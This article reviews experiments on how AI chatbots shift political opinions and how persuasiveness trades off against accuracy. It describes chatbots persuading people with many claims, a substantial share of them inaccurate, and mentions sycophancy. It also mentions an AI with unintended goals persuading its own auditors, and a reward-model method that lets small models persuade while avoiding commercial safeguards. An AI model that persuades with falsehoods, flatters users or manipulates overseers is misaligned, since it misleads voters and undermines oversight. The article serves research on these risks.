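# Experiments on political persuasion by AI chatbots, and what persuasion costs in accuracy

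## How the experiments measure persuasion, and three readings of the results

An AI chatbot is a program that holds written conversations in ordinary language. It uses a large language model (LLM), a statistical system trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots each week, and some ask about politics. Since 2024, researchers have run randomised experiments, with tens of thousands of participants in all, to test whether talking with a chatbot changes people's political opinions.

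Conversations with AI chatbots change people's political opinions, at least the opinions they report to researchers. A single conversation with a strong model about a policy question typically moves the average opinion by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. Chatbots that make many factual claims move it furthest, and the settings that made chatbots more persuasive often made them less accurate. Scholars disagree about what this means for politics outside the experiments. Some see a danger to democratic debate, while others expect chatbots to draw the public toward the views of experts. A third group doubts that much will happen either way, because few people have such conversations.

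### The standard experiment

Most of the evidence comes from one design. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare chatbots with human persuaders. In the first experiment, participants read a statement about British policy and rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned each participant a chatbot instructed to argue for the statement or a human with the same task. The two exchanged typed messages, typically for about 14 minutes and six rounds, and the participant rated the statement again. A control group talked to a chatbot about a nonpolitical topic. Other experiments use shorter conversations. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes one about the 2024 US presidential candidates in which conversations lasted roughly six minutes.

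The persuasion effect is the average second rating among the people whom the chatbot tried to persuade, minus the average second rating in the control group. The control group is needed because people's ratings can change between the first and second time without any persuasion. People may reconsider when asked the same question again, misremember their first answer, or rate everything a little more warmly after a pleasant conversation. These changes happen in the control group too, so the subtraction removes them. Some experiments use a control group that has no conversation, which accounts for the repeated question but not for the effect of a pleasant conversation. Participants are assigned at random, so with enough of them the groups start out alike in age, party and stubbornness, and a gap that opens between them must come from the persuasion. Adjusting for the first rating makes the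 estimate more precise.

By this measure, members of the public moved opinion by 4.7 points in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3 points. The chatbots moved it by about 13 points, 4.6 more than the debaters.

### What a 10-point effect looks like

An invented example shows how to calculate the persuasion effect. Suppose 200 people rate a proposal for free bus travel. Half of them then talk to a chatbot that argues for it, and the other half talk to one about gardening. Each half contains 20 people at each of five starting ratings, with an average of 45. The persuasive conversation raises everybody's rating by 12 points, and the gardening chat raises everybody's by 2. The averages end at 57 and 47, so the persuasion effect is 10 points. The table adds a second invented proposal, a night-time curfew for lorries,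 with the same averages but different starting opinions.

| Invented proposal | Starting ratings (20 people at each) | After the persuasive chat | After the gardening chat | Persuasion effect | New supporters after the persuasive chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free buses | 10, 30, 45, 55, 85 | 22, 42, 57, 67, 97 | 12, 32, 47, 57, 87 | 10 points | 20 of 100 |
| Lorry curfew | 10, 30, 35, 65, 85 | 22, 42, 47, 77, 97 | 12, 32, 37, 67, 87 | 10 points | 0 of 100 |

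A rating above 50 counts as support. Free buses gain 20 supporters because 20 people started just below the midpoint. The curfew gains none, although the effect is also exactly 10 points. An average shift of 10 points therefore does not mean that 10% of people changed sides. The share who did depends on how many people started near the midpoint and, in real data, also on how unevenly people move.

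Hackenburg and colleagues also measured how many participants changed sides. Among those who initially opposed the statement, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. Some of these people would have crossed the midpoint anyway, so the 16.5 percentage point gap between AI and humans is more informative than the 48%.

Some studies don't use a scale from 0 to 100, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviations to compare them. The standard deviation measures how widely opinions spread around their average. For the bus proposal, it is about 25 points at the start, so a 10-point effect is 0.4 standard deviations.

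Model scale is the size of a language model, which researchers measure by the number of its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) or by the computation used in its first training stage. Post-training is a later stage that shapes how the model behaves in conversation, including how polite it is, what it refuses and how much evidence it offers. Developers can also post-train a model specifically to persuade. A British team did this in a study of 19 models, which Hackenburg and Margetts (2025) summarise in *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*.

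### Persuasion that anyone can aim

The researchers choose which side the chatbot argues, sometimes at random, so it can end up arguing the weaker side. The case for alarm starts from the fact that a campaign, a government or a company could also choose the side.

Argyle (2025), in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science*, relates that worry to the role of persuasion in democracy. Democratic governments gain and keep their authority by persuading people, which is healthy as long as voters can weigh reliable information about many positions. Argyle doubts that voters can do this when chatbots are the persuaders. In the experiments, chatbots persuaded people by supplying information, a substantial part of which was false, and participants found the false claims as convincing as the true ones. Someone who changes their mind this way has not been persuaded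 by the better argument, even if the exchange felt reasonable. Argyle calls political decisions made on this basis "a fundamental threat to the legitimacy of democratic governance".

The commentary rates AI as a very good persuader on the average political issue, but probably not a superhuman one. That judgement is now out of date for typed conversation, because AI beat champion debaters six months later.

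Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, are more concerned with ownership. They compare the experimental results with political advertising, which on a realistic estimate shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, and conclude that AI persuasion works on a different scale. The comparison overstates the chatbots' advantage, because a point on a rating scale is not a vote. If conversation can move opinion more than most campaign tools, they ask, "who controls this capacity?" The chatbots in the election experiments had instructions to stay factual and still produced distortions, and an operator who profits from engagement might never give that instruction. Vargiu and Nai therefore want regulation to cover how companies train and optimise their models as well as what the models write. They expect future campaign rules to require openness about the aims of post-training,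 make operators tell users when they are talking to an AI, and limit political outreach.

Even small effects can be cause for alarm when rivals compete, because a small shift can decide a close election. Hackenburg and colleagues describe campaigns, lobbying firms and fundraising drives that compete for the same audience. The side with the most capable AI could beat the side with the stronger case or the more talented advocates. A limited supply of human workers would no longer hold back propagandists and fraudsters. The same paper raises the possibility that an AI system with objectives its makers did not intend could persuade its own auditors.

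### A pull toward expert opinion

Outside an experiment, most people who ask a chatbot about politics use one that nobody has told to take a side. A much more hopeful argument starts from what such a chatbot does by default.

In *Pro-social media*, Matthews sorts communication technologies by whether they push a population's views of reality apart or bring them together. The printing press was a diverging technology. It spread Protestant ideas as no earlier heretics could spread theirs, and it let readers compare texts and find contradictions. American television news was a converging technology. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the sets in use at the dinner hour were showing one of three network newscasts, which all relied on the same official sources. Matthews groups social media with the printing press and chatbots with television, because developers train rival models on much the same text and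 a model behaves in much the same way toward everyone until a user gives it context. His example is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. When users of Musk's platform X asked Grok about a video of a US immigration agent shooting a driver, it answered that the driver had not been trying to run the agent over, which contradicted what many of Musk's conservative followers believed.

The philosopher Dan Williams drew on this in "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion", a March 2026 essay on his site Conspicuous Cognition. Matthews had already quoted a line by Williams. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) credits Williams with the word "technocratising", and Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes his thesis: "LLMs are a technocratising force. They shift influence back towards expert opinion." On this view, social media had shifted influence from experts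 and gatekeepers to the public.

Williams argues that because AI companies compete to sell the most intelligent and accurate system, their models end up giving the answer experts would give on most factual questions. Human experts often fail to get that answer across, but Williams thinks chatbots will do better because they can respond to each person's particular doubts. Unlike a leaflet on vaccines, which addresses doubts in general, a chatbot can go through the evidence on one reader's doubt, and then on the next, without getting tired or cross. Experts can also be partisan and condescending, which their listeners resent. Chatbots convey the same opinion "without such status threats", according to the essay as quoted by Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site. As evidence, Williams cites the success of chatbots in talking people out of conspiracy theories, which many had thought beyond the reach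 of rational argument.

A model's owner could skew its answers. According to an unsigned summary, *LLMs May Push Public Opinion Back Toward Expert Consensus*, Williams again points to commercial incentives in reply, because customers of all political views need reliable answers and demonstrable bias hurts a company's reputation. This argument is stronger against gross bias than against a slant too slight for users to notice. Matthews concedes that even gross failures happen, recalling the episode in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler".

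Williams calls expert opinion "often biased and wrong" in a passage that Hvylya quotes, and says a technology that draws everyone toward it might reduce the diversity of opinion in society. He compares chatbots with the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago to assemble facts for citizens and policymakers, a scheme that relied too much on experts. Network television had the same defect in practice. Matthews recalls that in 1961 the head of CBS fired a reporter for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were protesting against segregation. Williams expects the effect to be only "at the margin", and thinks that bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would do more to reduce right-wing populism than any change in the information they receive.

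Matthews's more serious doubt concerns sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. If long conversations commonly end in flattery, each user gets a different picture of reality, and the comparison with television fails. He suspects this happens only to a minority of users but admits he does not know.

### The price of attention

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts the experimental results but questions whether people will have such conversations in the first place. Both the hopes and the fears about AI persuasion depend on their doing so. He argues that persuading someone who is listening is the "easy" part, that getting people's attention is hard, and that changing a view they have already formed is harder still. Experimenters avoid the attention problem by paying people to talk to a chatbot.

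Cost estimates partly support his argument. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. AI is cheaper by this estimate, but generating the chatbot's text costs almost nothing, so most of the remaining cost is presumably for reaching an audience.

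Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion". Participants sign up for long, information-dense messages and trust the AI as a source by default. Tadepalli takes their willingness to participate as a sign that they do not hold their beliefs very strongly. A canvasser, by contrast, first has to get people to listen. Tadepalli found little trace of AI persuasion in the 2026 US midterm elections or in foreign influence operations, and concludes that the laboratory results do not carry over to the real world.

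One laboratory result supports the emphasis on attention. The chatbots that beat the debaters averaged 294 words per reply. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a chatbot to about 51 words per reply and a human typing speed, it was no longer more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. The AI's advantage therefore depends on people being willing to read about 300 words at a time, and few voters would do that for an unsolicited text message. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a political science preprint, predicts that most people will continue to consume relatively little political news, however widely they use AI.

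These arguments apply more to overt persuasion, where a conversation is devoted to changing someone's view, than to stealth persuasion, where the chatbot slips in an argument when a topic comes up in ordinary use. In ordinary use, the user is already giving the chatbot their attention, so no campaign has to buy it.

### Where the readings part

Some of this disagreement can be tested, starting with what makes a chatbot persuasive. If it takes model scale or large stores of personal data, only the few organisations that have them would hold this power. If cheap post-training is enough, almost anyone could acquire it. Whether persuasion reduces accuracy matters most to Argyle and Williams, because she is alarmed by chatbots that persuade with false claims, while he is hopeful about chatbots that persuade with true ones. Simon's and Tadepalli's arguments depend on whether the effects reach voters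 whom nobody has paid to listen. If they do, the next question is whether they move those voters toward expert opinion or toward whatever the people who control the model prefer.

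## What makes a chatbot persuasive: model size, personal data or training

Much of the worry about personal data goes back to Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that used Facebook data on 50 million voters to target advertisements in the 2016 US presidential election. A chatbot could go further by writing a new argument for each person. Researchers call this personalisation. They give the chatbot data about a person and tell it to fit its arguments to them.

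Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested personalisation in online debates of about ten minutes. Each of 900 people in the United States debated either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4 on a question such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. The software assigned sides at random, so people often had to argue against their own view. In half of the conditions, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The topics fell into three groups by how strongly people felt about them, which made 12 conditions (2 × 2 × 3) with 50 debates in each. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

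### What the 64.4% figure compares

The headline result is that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, leaving out ties. No participant debated both opponents, so the figure compares pairs of participants, one who faced GPT-4 with personal data and one who faced a human without it. A pair is tied if the two opponents did equally well. The human did better in the other 35.6% of untied pairs, so the odds in GPT-4's favor were 0.644/0.356, or about 1.81. The paper reports this as an 81.2% rise in the odds of greater agreement with the opponent. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, runs from 26.0% to 160.7%, which is equivalent to GPT-4 doing better in about 56% to 72% of untied pairs.

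The 64.4% figure is not the share of participants whose minds GPT-4 changed. In a simpler analysis, Salvi and colleagues found that participants moved 0.36 points further toward GPT-4 with personal data than toward a human opponent on the scale from 1 to 5, equivalent to 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Part of this gap arose because the human opponents did badly. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, debating tended to strengthen participants' support for the side they had to argue.

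This comparison changes both the opponent and the data. GPT-4 without data was not statistically distinguishable from a human. Its odds were 21.9% higher, but the interval ran from 16.2% lower to 77.3% higher. This doesn't show that the data made the difference, because one result can be statistically significant and another not, even when the gap between them is small enough to be chance. Testing whether the data helped requires a direct comparison of GPT-4 with and without it.

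The original paper miscalculated the P value for that comparison as 0.04 and reported the difference as significant. (A P value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the data made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.) In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, gave the correct value as 0.07. GPT-4's odds were 48.7% higher with data than without, with a confidence interval from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. Each condition had only 150 debates. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 with personal data beat ordinary people in a timed debate, but leaves open whether the personal data contributed.

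### Tailored and generic messages

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, compared tailored and generic persuasion directly, using single messages instead of debates. GPT-4 wrote each participant a message of about 200 words on one of four policy issues. The message was either tailored to the participant's actual characteristics, tailored to false characteristics, or generic. Averaged over the issues, the tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 points and the generic ones by 6.20, a difference that could easily be chance (P = 0.226). On two of the issues, sanctions on China and support for NATO, the tailored messages did clearly worse. Giving GPT-4 more characteristics, up to nine, did not reliably make its messages more persuasive.

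The messages tailored to false characteristics moved opinion by only 3.12 points, reliably less than the generic ones. So GPT-4 was using the data, and doing so could make its messages less persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations for why accurate data did not help. The best case for a policy may be similar for everyone. GPT-4's picture of what particular groups believe may be wrong. Or it may be right about a group's average view, but GPT-4 may stereotype the group's members, which puts them off.

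The first explanation matters most for the future, because it would still apply to a better model. Tailoring helps only if different arguments persuade different people. If the same argument works best on both a retired Conservative and a student who votes Green, knowing which of them is reading gives a chatbot no advantage.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear gain from tailoring. They ran two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, one on immigration and the other on politics in school classrooms. GPT-4 tried to change each person's view with a generic message, a tailored message, or a six-turn conversation in which it either argued its case or conducted a "motivational interview", a counselling technique that draws out people's own reasons for changing. The team expected the effects to grow in that order,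 but most were similar, at 2.5 to 4 points, and the interview, in which GPT-4 offered no information of its own, was often the weakest.

### Why a larger model gains less and less

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 models to find out how steeply persuasiveness rises with model size. Twenty-two were open models, which anyone can download, with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters. The team gave these the same general post-training so that differences in training would not be mistaken for effects of size. The other two were the leading commercial models GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. In spring 2024, 25,982 US adults gave their opinion on one of ten policy issues, most of them after reading a single model-written message of 150 to 250 words.

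A model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 points. Larger models did better, along a logarithmic curve:

persuasion effect = a + 1.26 × ln(N)

Here N is the number of parameters, ln is the natural logarithm and a is a constant. Multiplying N by ten always adds 1.26 × ln(10), or about 2.9 points. The returns diminish because each tenfold increase takes ten times as many additional parameters as the one before. Going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters takes 63 billion more, and going from 70 billion to 700 billion takes another 630 billion for the same gain.

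Even the logarithmic curve may overstate how much size helps, because a curve that levels off fitted the data somewhat better. The levelling curve predicts that a model with 30 trillion parameters would be 1.25 points more persuasive than one with 300 billion, while the logarithmic curve predicts 5.8. Both predictions go far beyond the models tested, and the companies have not published the sizes of the two commercial models. Among the models tested, Qwen1.5-7B, with 7 billion parameters, was not significantly less persuasive than Claude 3 Opus.

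The team proposes that large models persuade better because they reliably do what the prompt asks, and that the best models have no room left to improve on this. They scored every message on whether it was legible, stayed on the topic and argued for the right side. Small models often failed one of these tests, while the commercial models never did. Once the team controlled for this score, size no longer predicted persuasiveness, and neither did message length, readability or the use of moral or emotional language. But the team could not assign scores at random, so the score may reflect some other quality that they did not measure. Messages of 200 words may also be too short to show what else a large model can do.

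### The UK study of 19 models

The British study of 19 models tested size, personal data and training together, in conversations, and was large enough to detect effects that the earlier experiments would have missed. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments on 707 political issues, with 76,977 responses from 42,357 people. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) gives the number of participants as nearly 77,000, which counts people again for each experiment they joined.

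The first experiment mainly compared models of different sizes. The second tested ways of training a model to persuade, and the third tested the newest commercial models at the time, including GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Participants were British adults, who had to stay in the conversation for at least two turns and could continue for up to ten. Their payment was the same however long they stayed, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes. For each conversation, the model, its persuasion strategy (one of eight) and whether it received personal data were chosen at random. The table shows how much each change added to the persuasion effect.

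| Change | Effect without the change (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of one message, GPT-4o | 6.1 | 2.94 |
| Conversation instead of one message, GPT-4.5 | 6.9 | 3.60 |
| Ten times the training computation | 10.6 | 1.59 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 8.6 | 3.50 |
| Reward model, open models | 7.3 | 2.32 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.63 |
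| Training on successful dialogues, open models | 7.3 | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Personal data | 8.5 | 0.43 |

Hackenburg and colleagues put the advantage of conversation at 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5, although a gain of 2.94 points over 6.1 is about 48%. Argyle and colleagues found no advantage, but the conflict may be smaller than it looks. Conversations in the Argyle study lasted a few minutes at most, and its effects were generally smaller. A gain of 41% to 52% on an effect of 2.5 to 4 points is only 1 to 2 points, and the study could not reliably detect differences below about 1.5. Hackenburg's UK study is much larger, so its result deserves more weight, at least for people willing to talk for nine minutes.

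### Personal data helps a little

The UK team tried three ways of using personal data. They put the participant's first rating and written reasons for it into the model's instructions. They trained models on conversations that came with this information and nine other facts, such as age, party and trust in AI. They also gave the same data to the reward model. On average, personal data added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64), about a twentieth of the effect without it. No method added more than 1 point.

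This result is more consistent with the earlier experiments than their headline findings suggest. An advantage of half a point would have been too small for Argyle and colleagues to detect, and the corrected result from Salvi and colleagues is compatible with either a small or a large gain. A real but small benefit best explains all four studies.

This result concerns personal facts given to the chatbot before the conversation. A chatbot without them can still answer the particular doubts a person raises during the conversation, as Williams expects. The UK comparison does not measure how much this helps, because the chatbot could do it in both groups. None of these experiments gave the persuader months of someone's private chats, which a company that runs a popular chatbot may well have. Those chats could reveal much more about a person than age and party do, but tailoring arguments to them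 might still add little, because much the same arguments seem to work on most people.

### Separating size from training

Across all the models in the UK study, a tenfold increase in training computation was associated with a gain of 1.59 points (interval 1.07 to 2.13). This figure is not directly comparable with the 2.9 points in the study of single messages, because computation depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters. The gain was 1.83 points among the open models that the team had given identical post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. Size clearly helps here, because these models did not differ in post-training.

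Among the models that companies had post-trained themselves, the gain was only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. Grok-3 took about 12 times as much computation to train as GPT-4o, by outside estimates, yet it moved opinion by 9.05 points, compared with 11.76 for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. This doesn't show that size stops mattering among the largest models, because xAI, which makes Grok-3, and OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, post-train their models in different ways and do not publish the details. Post-training that makes a model terse or cautious can hide an advantage of size, while post-training that makes a large model especially forthcoming can make the effect of size look bigger than it is.

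The two versions of GPT-4o come closest to a clean test. The researchers treat them as the same size with different post-training, and the newer one was 3.50 points more persuasive. Dividing by the gain from scale shows how much computation it would take to match that:

3.50 / 1.59 ≈ 2.2 tenfold steps, and 10^2.2 ≈ 160

By this estimate, a company would need about 160 times the computation to gain as much from size as OpenAI gained from several months of post-training. The multiple is very uncertain because it depends exponentially on the slope, and it ranges from about 44 to about 1,900 across the slope's interval. The 3.50 points also include conversations in which the reward model helped choose the replies. Without them, the two versions differ by about 3.1 points, and the multiple is about 95. All of these multiples are large, so the uncertainty doesn't change the conclusion that training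 can matter more than size.

### Choosing the most persuasive reply

OpenAI's post-training is secret, but the UK team also built its own. Its most successful method leaves the persuading model unchanged and adds a reward model, a second model that scores candidate replies. To make the reward model, the team trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 persuasive conversations and data on how far each had moved the participant's opinion. The reward model learned to predict how much a participant's opinion would change, based on the conversation so far. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one that the reward model scored highest.

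Using the reward model to choose among drafts added 2.32 points on the open models but 0.63 on commercial models, perhaps because the commercial models' drafts resemble one another more closely. If all 12 drafts are about equally good, it hardly matters which one the reward model picks. The drafts for a given turn also all followed the same persuasion strategy, so the reward model could not pick evidence over storytelling when evidence would have worked better. The researchers therefore regard their figure as a lower bound.

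The researchers also trained the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues from the first experiment. This is a standard way to teach a model a style, but it did not make the models significantly more persuasive. One possible reason, which the study does not test, is that some conversations succeeded because the listener was easy to persuade. A model that imitates them learns whatever the chatbot did, whether or not it helped. The reward model was trained on failures as well as successes, so it had a better chance of learning what separates them.

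### Who could build one

The preprint *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that the reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9. That put it level with or ahead of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a large commercial model. Llama3.1-8B has 8 billion parameters, and models of that size can run on a laptop. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build a highly persuasive system this way and avoid any safeguards in the commercial models.

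The method needs little computing power, but its other requirements are harder to meet. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the team trained through OpenAI's service, so the laptop model relied on a commercial model to select its replies. Training the reward model also took tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants, whose opinions the team measured before and after. The team has kept the raw conversations private to protect those participants. A national campaign or a government could pay to collect its own. Someone working alone would probably have to wait until somebody released a trained reward model, after which the method would cost almost nothing.

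The largest gain from training came between two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The newer version was more persuasive but less accurate, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what changed or whether anyone there intended to make it more persuasive. A developer could presumably make such a change to a chatbot that millions of people already use, without building a larger model or collecting more data about them. Rules that applied only above a certain model size would miss this kind of change, as well as the laptop model. The results therefore favour the approach of Vargiu and Nai, who want regulation to cover how companies train their models.

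## Why the most persuasive chatbots were often less accurate

The eight persuasion strategies in the UK study of 19 models were instructions, or prompts, that told the chatbot how to argue. The basic prompt only told it to be as persuasive as it could. The information prompt told it to present lots of high-quality facts and evidence. Other prompts told it to use stories, point out that similar people agree, or use techniques from human campaigning. Moral reframing, for example, means presenting a policy as serving the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing means asking about the listener's views at length before making any argument.

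The information prompt, which emphasized facts, worked best. It moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. The next-best prompt beat the basic one by only 1.37 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than giving the chatbot no strategy. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that these techniques may still work for human persuaders, since people may find a machine less empathetic.

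### Counting and checking the claims

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the success of the information prompt to information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. They used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 claims from 91,000 conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). They counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate.

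Two professional fact-checkers did the same work by hand on 198 messages. In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues report that the human and automated counts correlated at 0.87 and the accuracy scores at 0.84, where 1 is a perfect correlation. This is good agreement, but the test was fairly easy. The team chose messages whose accuracy ranged evenly from 0 to 100, and these are easier to rank than typical messages, most of which are fairly accurate. All 198 came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the test is weaker evidence about the other models. An automated checker that scored every claim exactly ten points below the humans would also correlate perfectly with them. Comparisons between chatbots are therefore more trustworthy than the accuracy figure for any one of them.

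Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between the study's conditions (combinations of model, prompt, training and personal data), and for 75% among models that companies had post-trained themselves. These percentages don't show why some participants changed their views more than others.

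The number of claims is probably not the whole explanation. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation on the open models. At 0.30 points per claim, that would raise persuasion by about 0.35 points, but the reward model raised it by 2.32, so it seems to have selected for other qualities too.

### More claims and a larger share of errors

Overall, 81% of the chatbots' claims were accurate. Among the open models with identical post-training, larger ones were more accurate as well as more persuasive. Among the commercial models, newer and larger ones were not necessarily more accurate. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for a small open model with 8 billion parameters. GPT-3.5, released more than two years before GPT-4.5, had an error rate about 13 percentage points lower than GPT-4.5's.

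The information prompt made the most persuasive models less accurate, even though it asked for high-quality facts. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with this prompt, compared with 78% with the others. The model also made more than 25 claims per conversation with the prompt, up from fewer than 10. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. One plausible reason, which the study did not test, is that a model that has to keep producing facts runs out of those it can state reliably and turns to figures and studies it is more likely to get wrong.

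The table sets the change in persuasion beside the change in accuracy for four other comparisons.

| Change | Persuasion effect (points) | Share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Reward model, open models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training on successful dialogues, open models | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Instruction to use fabricated information, Llama3.1-405B | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

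To see what a determined persuader could achieve, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to find the 500 conversations whose settings promised the largest effect. These moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. The chatbot made 22.5 claims in them, of which 30.0% were inaccurate. The averages for all conversations were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. (This is lower than the overall 19%, probably because it gives a conversation with three claims the same weight as one with 25.) Multiplying gives the approximate number of inaccurate claims per conversation:

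maximum persuasion: 22.5 × 0.300 ≈ 6.8

average: 5.6 × 0.160 ≈ 0.9

The most persuasive conversations also contain more accurate claims, about 15.8 compared with the usual 4.7. That is more than three times as many, while inaccurate claims increase more than sevenfold. Williams could cite the 16 accurate claims as evidence that chatbots inform people. But the listener also hears about seven inaccurate claims, which is Argyle's objection, and has no easy way to tell which ones they are.

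### Whether the falsehoods do the persuading

Inaccurate claims could accompany persuasion without causing it. If chatbots persuade by making many claims, and are less accurate when they make many claims, then the most persuasive chatbots will be the least accurate even if people find false claims no more convincing than true ones.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether inaccuracy itself makes a chatbot more persuasive by telling Llama3.1-405B, a large open model, to use fabricated information. It became no more persuasive. But this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.51 percentage points. At 20 claims per conversation, that is about one extra inaccurate claim in every two conversations. Better evidence comes from comparing all the conditions in the study. Once the researchers held the total number of claims constant, conditions with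 more inaccurate claims were not significantly more persuasive in any of the three experiments.

False claims seem to persuade about as well as true ones, so a campaign that cares only about persuading people has no reason to check its chatbot's facts.

In the UK study, imitating successful dialogues made the open models more accurate and no less persuasive, and larger open models were both more accurate and more persuasive. Accuracy fell with other ways of making chatbots more persuasive, including the information prompt, the reward model and whatever OpenAI changed in GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025.

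### What the debaters could not match

In the 2026 contest with expert humans, the researchers restricted how much the AI could write, which allows a closer look at density. The contest had four experiments and 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people whom an AI or a human tried to persuade. The AI used the information prompt in all three experiments on political opinions. In the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders beat the AI's average by more than chance would explain.

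Hackenburg and colleagues then coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours. The debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their past conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterward they made 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, which could be chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

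Limiting the AI to human speed and message length removed that lead and cut its claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Listeners' ratings of how much they learned and how strong the arguments were each fell by about 12 points, roughly twice the drop in their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood.

The limit changed several things at once, since the AI wrote less and people had to wait about a minute and a half for each reply. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, which suggests that density matters more than length. But the debaters made only 1.6 more claims per conversation after coaching, a 54% increase, which means they went from about three claims to between four and five. They matched an AI that made about 12, which complicates the explanation. Either additional claims quickly become less persuasive, or good debaters persuade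 people more with each claim.

Accuracy mattered little to the listeners. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. If only accurate claims persuaded people, the total should have predicted persuasion less well than the number of accurate claims did. Thirteen groups is a small sample, but ratings of individual conversations suggest the same conclusion. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims also did as much as accurate ones to make listeners feel they had learned a lot.

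Some of the AI models were more accurate on average than the humans in the contest, and others were far less accurate. A campaign that replaced its canvassers with a chatbot could therefore make what voters hear more or less accurate, depending on the model.

In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to an AI that explained what a donation achieves gave an average of 21.3 pence more than a control group. Professional canvassers who had raised money for the charity's former fundraising firm increased the average donation by 6.6 pence. Specific facts about results worked well here, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action. Most of the evidence that dense information persuades people is about changing their opinions.

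### Newer models that did worse with facts

The UK study tested the information prompt on models from 2025 or earlier. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same prompt on seven newer models, with 19,145 participants in the United States. The chatbots argued about a $15 minimum wage and about lower college fees for illegal immigrants. The study measured the share of people who took the chatbot's side, so its figures are percentage points of people rather than points on an opinion scale.

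The information prompt gave no overall advantage, and it made OpenAI's models clearly less persuasive. GPT-4.1 persuaded 12.7% of people with the information prompt and 17.1% with a plain instruction to persuade. For GPT-5, the figures were 11.0% and 20.4%. This loss is the finding to take seriously because it appears twice. Claude and Grok did somewhat better with the information prompt in both experiments, but by less than one percentage point in the larger one, which is well within chance. Gemini did better in one experiment and worse in the other.

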